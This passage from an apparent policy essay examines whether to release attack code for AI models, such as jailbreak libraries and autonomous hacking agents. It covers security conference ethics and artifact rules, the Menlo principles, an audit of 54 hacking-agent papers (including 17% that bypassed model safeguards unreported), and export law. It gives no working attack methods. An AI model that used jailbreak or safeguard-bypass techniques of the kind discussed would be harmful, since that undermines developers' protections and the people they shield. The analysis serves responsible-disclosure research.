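The objection is weaker for software that takes experts months to build, where a delay can be valuable if defenders use it. The objection is also weaker for attackers with little skill, since competent researchers had set up the agents that did the rebuilding. But withholding a framework won't stop everyone who couldn't have written it, because people can learn jailbreaks without one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the armed group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking.

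Rebuilding has little bearing on benchmark integrity. A company that can rebuild every published jailbreak still doesn't know which twelve MLCommons chose.

The objection also undermines the claim that withholding code does more harm than good. If attackers can easily rebuild an attack from the paper, defenders can too, so they lose little when a developer withholds the code, although they usually have more attacks to rebuild. They do lose the ability to compare results, because two teams' versions of the same attack can have quite different success rates. That is a good reason for researchers to share one standard version, but gated access would be enough, provided they can get it.

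## What do conferences and laws require, and what do authors do?

Security conferences influence researchers' decisions about publishing attack code with a paper. The main ones now ask authors to account for the harm their work could do, and most of these also ask for the code.

### Ethics rules at six security conferences

USENIX Security had the strictest ethics rules for 2026. Its authors must add an appendix of up to one page that identifies everyone the research might affect, during the work or after publication. They must list the harms they have reduced and those that remain, and give separate reasons for doing the research and for publishing it. USENIX, the association that runs the conference, reminds authors that the most ethical choice is sometimes not to publish.

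USENIX also tells authors not to assume that a similar earlier project's ethical analysis applies to their own, because an action that was justified then may not be justified now. By that standard, MobileCybench's developers could not have defended their release just by citing the choice made for Cybench.

The other conferences require less. IEEE S&P requires an ethics section in every paper, but the section can be just the word "None". ACM CCS's *Call for Papers* requires one only for papers that raise concerns, such as those analysing real-world vulnerabilities, and refers authors to the USENIX rules for details. NDSS makes the section optional, but authors must still address the possible negative consequences of publishing. IEEE Euro S&P's *Call for Papers* also requires authors to address these consequences, but does not ask for a separate section. ACM ASIACCS's *Call for Papers* asks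 authors to clarify any concerns about "highly critical vulnerabilities or exploits" and gives little further guidance.

| Conference (2026) | Ethics section | Harm from publishing | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security | Required | List harms and mitigations, justify publishing | Required, or a reason for withholding it |
| IEEE S&P | Required, may say "None" | No specific rule | Strongly encouraged |
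| IEEE Euro S&P | Not required | Discuss in the paper | Public by default, with exceptions |
| ACM CCS | Required if concerns arise | Weigh risks against benefits | Required, or a reason for withholding it |
| NDSS | Optional | Anticipate and address | Strongly encouraged after acceptance |
| ACM ASIACCS | Not required | Clarify any concerns | Expected for reviewers, or a reason for withholding it |

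All six can reject a paper that handles ethics badly, and NDSS and IEEE Euro S&P say they may do so no matter how good the science is. USENIX Security's chairs can reject a paper without review if its ethics statement is missing or inadequate.

*Reflection, Education, Consistency* (Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in practice, based on 99 calls for papers and interviews with 20 security researchers. USENIX Security, IEEE S&P and NDSS each have an ethics committee that advises the programme chairs, who decide. The committee examines the papers that reviewers flag and can question the authors. Some interviewees worried that a paper with risky code may never reach the committee if its reviewers are interested only in the technical results.

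Conferences have enforced the formal requirements. According to Hantke and colleagues, when USENIX Security first made ethics sections mandatory, for 2025, it rejected more than 20% of submissions in the first cycle, mainly because the section was missing. That figure doesn't measure how often conferences reject papers for giving poor reasons for releasing code.

The rules are still changing. For 2027, IEEE S&P asks authors who develop new tools, including new modes of attack, to discuss in detail whether and how people could use them for harm. A framework that packages old attacks is still a new tool, so this clause should apply to it.

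### The principles behind the rules

Four of the six conferences refer authors to the Menlo Report, directly or through the USENIX rules. The 2012 report was an attempt to write down ethical principles for all research on information technology. It came out after researchers had argued about questions such as whether they could infiltrate botnets (networks of hijacked computers).

The Menlo Report has four principles. Respect for persons means treating people as entitled to decide for themselves, usually by getting their consent. Beneficence means avoiding harm where possible, and otherwise making sure the benefits justify it. Justice concerns who gets the benefits and who bears the burdens. Respect for law and public interest means obeying the law and being open and accountable.

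In most release statements for attack code, authors appeal only to beneficence, claiming that the benefits outweigh the harms. The other principles raise further questions. The people whose systems someone might attack with the code never agreed to that risk. A release may also help large AI companies, which can act on it, while harming small firms that never hear about it.

The principles can also conflict, since a release might do more good than harm overall and still violate the rights of the people it harms. USENIX tells authors facing this conflict to explain which course they chose and why, but doesn't say which principle should take priority. Happe and colleagues find similar disagreement among other ethical traditions. An approach that builds accountability and authorisation into a tool's design favours restricted deployment, while the hacker tradition of full disclosure favours open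 source.

Hantke and colleagues' interviewees found the Menlo Report not very "actionable". That complaint is fair for attack code, because an author can accept all four of the report's principles and still not know how many people will misuse a package. None of the four largest conferences mentioned the report in a call for papers until 2022.

### Pressure to publish the code

The same conferences ask for artifacts (the code, data and other materials behind a paper) so that other researchers can check the results. USENIX Security requires authors to share these when they submit the paper, or to explain why they can't.

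Some conferences allow exceptions to artifact sharing for attack papers. USENIX accepts that authors may need to withhold artifacts to prevent attackers from using them "before defenses are deployed". ACM CCS similarly accepts the risks of releasing adversarial methods "prematurely" as a reason not to share them, and IEEE Euro S&P gives malware samples as an example of material that authors may be unable to share.

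The first two exceptions assume that a defence is coming, as it usually is for a software flaw. Prompt injection has no patch, so authors could use these exceptions to withhold code indefinitely, or reviewers could refuse to accept them. The exceptions hardly cover a collection of old jailbreaks, which companies have already had time to block.

Authors who withhold code without an accepted reason can lose their publication. USENIX Security's *Ethics and open science policy* threatens immediate rejection, even of conditionally accepted papers. Authors can also lose an acceptance by submitting their artifacts late, according to secartifacts' *Submission instructions* for the conference's availability checks. Undecided authors therefore have a strong personal reason to release their code, since the penalties would fall on them and most of the harm from a release would fall on strangers.

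USENIX also requires authors who provide artifacts at submission to keep them public as a condition of acceptance. Authors who want to withhold an exploit therefore have to decide before they submit, and they can't easily withdraw code they've shared if stronger models later make it more dangerous. USENIX doesn't specifically ask authors to reassess released artifacts, but its general advice is that teams should document and try to remedy unexpected harm from their past research.

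ACM CCS is more flexible. It expects authors to share whatever they ethically can, and when they can't share everything, it encourages them to provide partial, synthetic or redacted artifacts that still let reviewers assess the method. Reviewers must keep the artifacts confidential, so they could in principle check an exploit that the public never sees.

The ACM ASIACCS 2027 *Call for Papers* lists a missing open-science appendix among the grounds for rejecting a paper without review. It doesn't list a missing ethics appendix, and authors can leave that appendix out if they believe their work raises no concerns. This makes some sense, because everyone has to say something about their code and many papers raise no ethical concerns. But it means authors who haven't thought about misuse may notice only the demand for openness.

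Many attack libraries for AI models are published at machine-learning conferences. NeurIPS, one of the largest, has authors complete a checklist. In the 2025 version, they state whether their paper discusses harmful effects on society, which can include malicious use, and whether it describes safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. Authors may answer no if they give a justification. The safeguards question is about data and models, so someone releasing a library of attacks could easily conclude that it doesn't apply.

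### What 54 papers reported

Happe and Cito (2026), in *Recognition Without Mitigation*, audited 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 to see how authors dealt with these issues in practice. Each paper presented an AI agent that carries out hacking tasks, such as breaking into a web application or gaining more privileges on a machine. Of the 54 papers, 35 came from a database search, and the other 19 cited one of two influential early papers.

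They scored each paper on eleven dimensions, including whether the authors recognised dual use, weighed harms against benefits, protected the experiment, set conditions on release and advised defenders. They derived ten of the dimensions from the Menlo principles and the 2026 conference rules. The eleventh, about future models, has no counterpart in the conference rules. For most dimensions, a paper could score explicit, partial or absent.

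| What the paper reported | Share of the 54 papers |
|---|---|
| At least one measure to protect the experiment | 91% |
| Dual use | 57% |
| Both harms and benefits | 44% |
| Publicly released code | 39% |
| Any advice for defenders | 31% |
| A concrete measure against misuse | 15% |
| An explicit weighing of harms against benefits | 7% |
| Withholding or gating code for security reasons | 7% |
| That better models would increase the potential for misuse | 4% |

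The gap between the first and sixth rows is especially striking. Nearly all the teams took precautions such as running the agent in an isolated environment or having a person approve its commands. These precautions stop an agent from damaging the wrong machine during a test, but they don't stop a criminal who downloads the agent, because he can remove the isolation and approve every command himself.

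Happe and Cito emphasise that 57% of papers recognised dual use but only 15% reported a concrete measure against misuse. They counted a measure as concrete if the authors told the companies responsible about new flaws or bypassed safeguards, withheld or restricted access to the code for security reasons, or gave defenders advice specific to AI attackers.

This definition may be too strict. The agents in these papers mostly automated well-known attacks, and ordinary advice to install updates works against such attacks whether a person or an agent carries them out. Counting general advice as well raises the share from 15% to 33% and seems fairer for agents that only exploit old flaws.

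Happe and Cito also calculated a very generous upper limit by assuming that every paper that didn't mention its code had withheld it to prevent misuse, and that every team that protected its experiment had recognised dual use. Under these assumptions, 96% of papers recognised the risk and 70% did something about it, so a gap remains, though its size depends heavily on the definitions.

Of the papers, 39% released their code and another 11% printed offensive prompts without releasing all of the code. The other half kept both private, with 7% giving security as the reason and 43% not saying whether the code was available. Some authors in the 43% may have kept their code private because it was dangerous, but others may have been unwilling to tidy it up or may have hoped to sell it, so it would be wrong to describe the whole half as cautious.

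In 17% of the papers, the authors bypassed a model's safeguards to make it comply with their requests, and none of those papers reported telling the model's developer. Happe and Cito think authors have come to see such bypasses as a normal by-product of the work, but want authors to report them as they would a software flaw. Reporting would be more useful if more AI companies had a working way to receive such reports.

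These figures may not apply directly to attack libraries. Happe and Cito excluded benchmarks and capability evaluations, which rules out projects like Cybench and JailbreakBench. Developers of a hacking agent also arguably have more to justify than developers who package old jailbreaks.

One author did the main coding and discussed difficult cases with the other. Two AI models also coded the papers, and both authors reviewed every disagreement. Happe and Cito had published their own penetration-testing tool and didn't exclude papers based on authorship, so they may have scored some of their own work.

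The audit also covers only what authors reported. A team could have warned an AI company privately without mentioning it, and Happe and Cito describe a missing measure as a gap in reporting, not as misconduct.

Most of the papers came out before the 2026 rules, and many appeared at other conferences or only as preprints. Only 37% had the separate ethics section that USENIX Security and IEEE S&P now require, but most of the authors had no reason to include one. The audit is therefore a baseline for judging the new rules and can't show whether they work.

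### Hosting sites and export law

Developers who never submit a paper can ignore conference rules, but they still need somewhere to host their code. In 2021, GitHub rewrote its policy to explicitly allow exploits and other dual-use security research but forbid using the site to directly support unlawful attacks. Such a policy mainly governs how people use the site and leaves the decision to publish to the developer.

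In 2013, members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement between governments to control exports of weapons and dual-use goods, added intrusion software to the list of controlled items. The European Union's Regulation 2021/821 also covers it. According to Happe and colleagues, critics objected that these controls hinder routine work such as sharing information about flaws across borders or running international bug-bounty programmes, which pay people to report flaws. After protests from researchers and companies between 2015 and 2017, the United States declined to implement the original wording, and the Arrangement's members narrowed it to allow harmless security work.

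Both sets of controls generally exempt software "in the public domain", which here means that anyone may pass it on without restriction. Publishing an exploit can therefore be legally simpler than sending it privately to a colleague abroad. A developer who restricts access to reduce misuse may lose the exemption, because approved users usually can't pass the code on. So export law might discourage the more cautious kind of release, although the exceptions for security work will cover many private exchanges between researchers.

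Neither set of rules was written for jailbreaks, and it isn't clear whether a paragraph of persuasive text counts as intrusion software. Developers who package working exploits and share them only with approved people in other countries have a much stronger reason to get legal advice.

### Does writing an ethics statement change the decision?

USENIX wants the statement to affect what authors do. In its guidelines, it tells them to ask how someone outside the project would judge the work, and not to make a decision first and then look for an ethical argument to support it. For 2027, USENIX also says authors should address ethics before they begin the research.

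Interviews by Hantke and colleagues provide some evidence that the requirement helps. More than half of interviewees said ethics sections made them reflect on their research. One had thought more about ethics for USENIX Security in 2025 than for any other conference, and now uses that analysis as a starting point for later papers. Supporters of a mandatory section also argue that the worst problems come from authors who don't realise ethics applies to their work, and that an optional section won't reach them.

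Other interviews suggest that some authors treat the section as paperwork. Two junior researchers described copying text from other papers or having a language model write the section. A senior one compared strict enforcement to complicated password rules, which led people to reuse passwords and choose weaker ones. A sample of twenty volunteers is too small to show how common either reaction is, and people who care about ethics were probably more likely to agree to an interview.

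Reviewers also read the statement only after the authors have built the tool and possibly posted a preprint and the code. Some interviewees thought rejection still worked as a deterrent because an unethical paper that ends up at a lesser conference has "basically no impact". That may be true of an academic career, but criminals can use the work wherever it appears. One interviewee had also seen a leading conference accept a paper that another had rejected on ethical grounds.

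Happe and Cito expect that the gap they found may survive the new rules, because authors can satisfy most of them by describing stakeholders and possible harms. Their data offer some support, since most papers that recognised dual use still released code or offensive prompts (19 of 31, compared with 8 of the 23 that didn't recognise it). Authors who plan a release may be more likely to discuss misuse because they have more need to. In that case, the discussion would have come after the decision to release, as the sceptics suspect.

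A statement seems most likely to change a decision if authors write it before the code is public and have to be specific. Happe and Cito recommend that conferences ask directly about release conditions and advice for defenders, and that authors explain how better models would affect their analysis. Hantke and colleagues cite proposals for registering studies in advance and for shared boards that review them early. Happe and colleagues suggest that dedicated boards assess the most dangerous tools before publication. But senior interviewees told Hantke and colleagues that conference committees lack the capacity to review studies earlier, and that a previous advice service had closed partly because few people used it.

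Researchers could repeat the audit on papers written under the 2026 rules. If many more papers have an ethics section but the share with a concrete measure against misuse stays near 15%, the sceptics are probably right. A rise in that share would be encouraging, but it could also mean that authors only got better at reporting what they already did. Comparing the code from early preprints with the code from the final papers would test this more directly, by showing whether authors removed or restricted anything after review.
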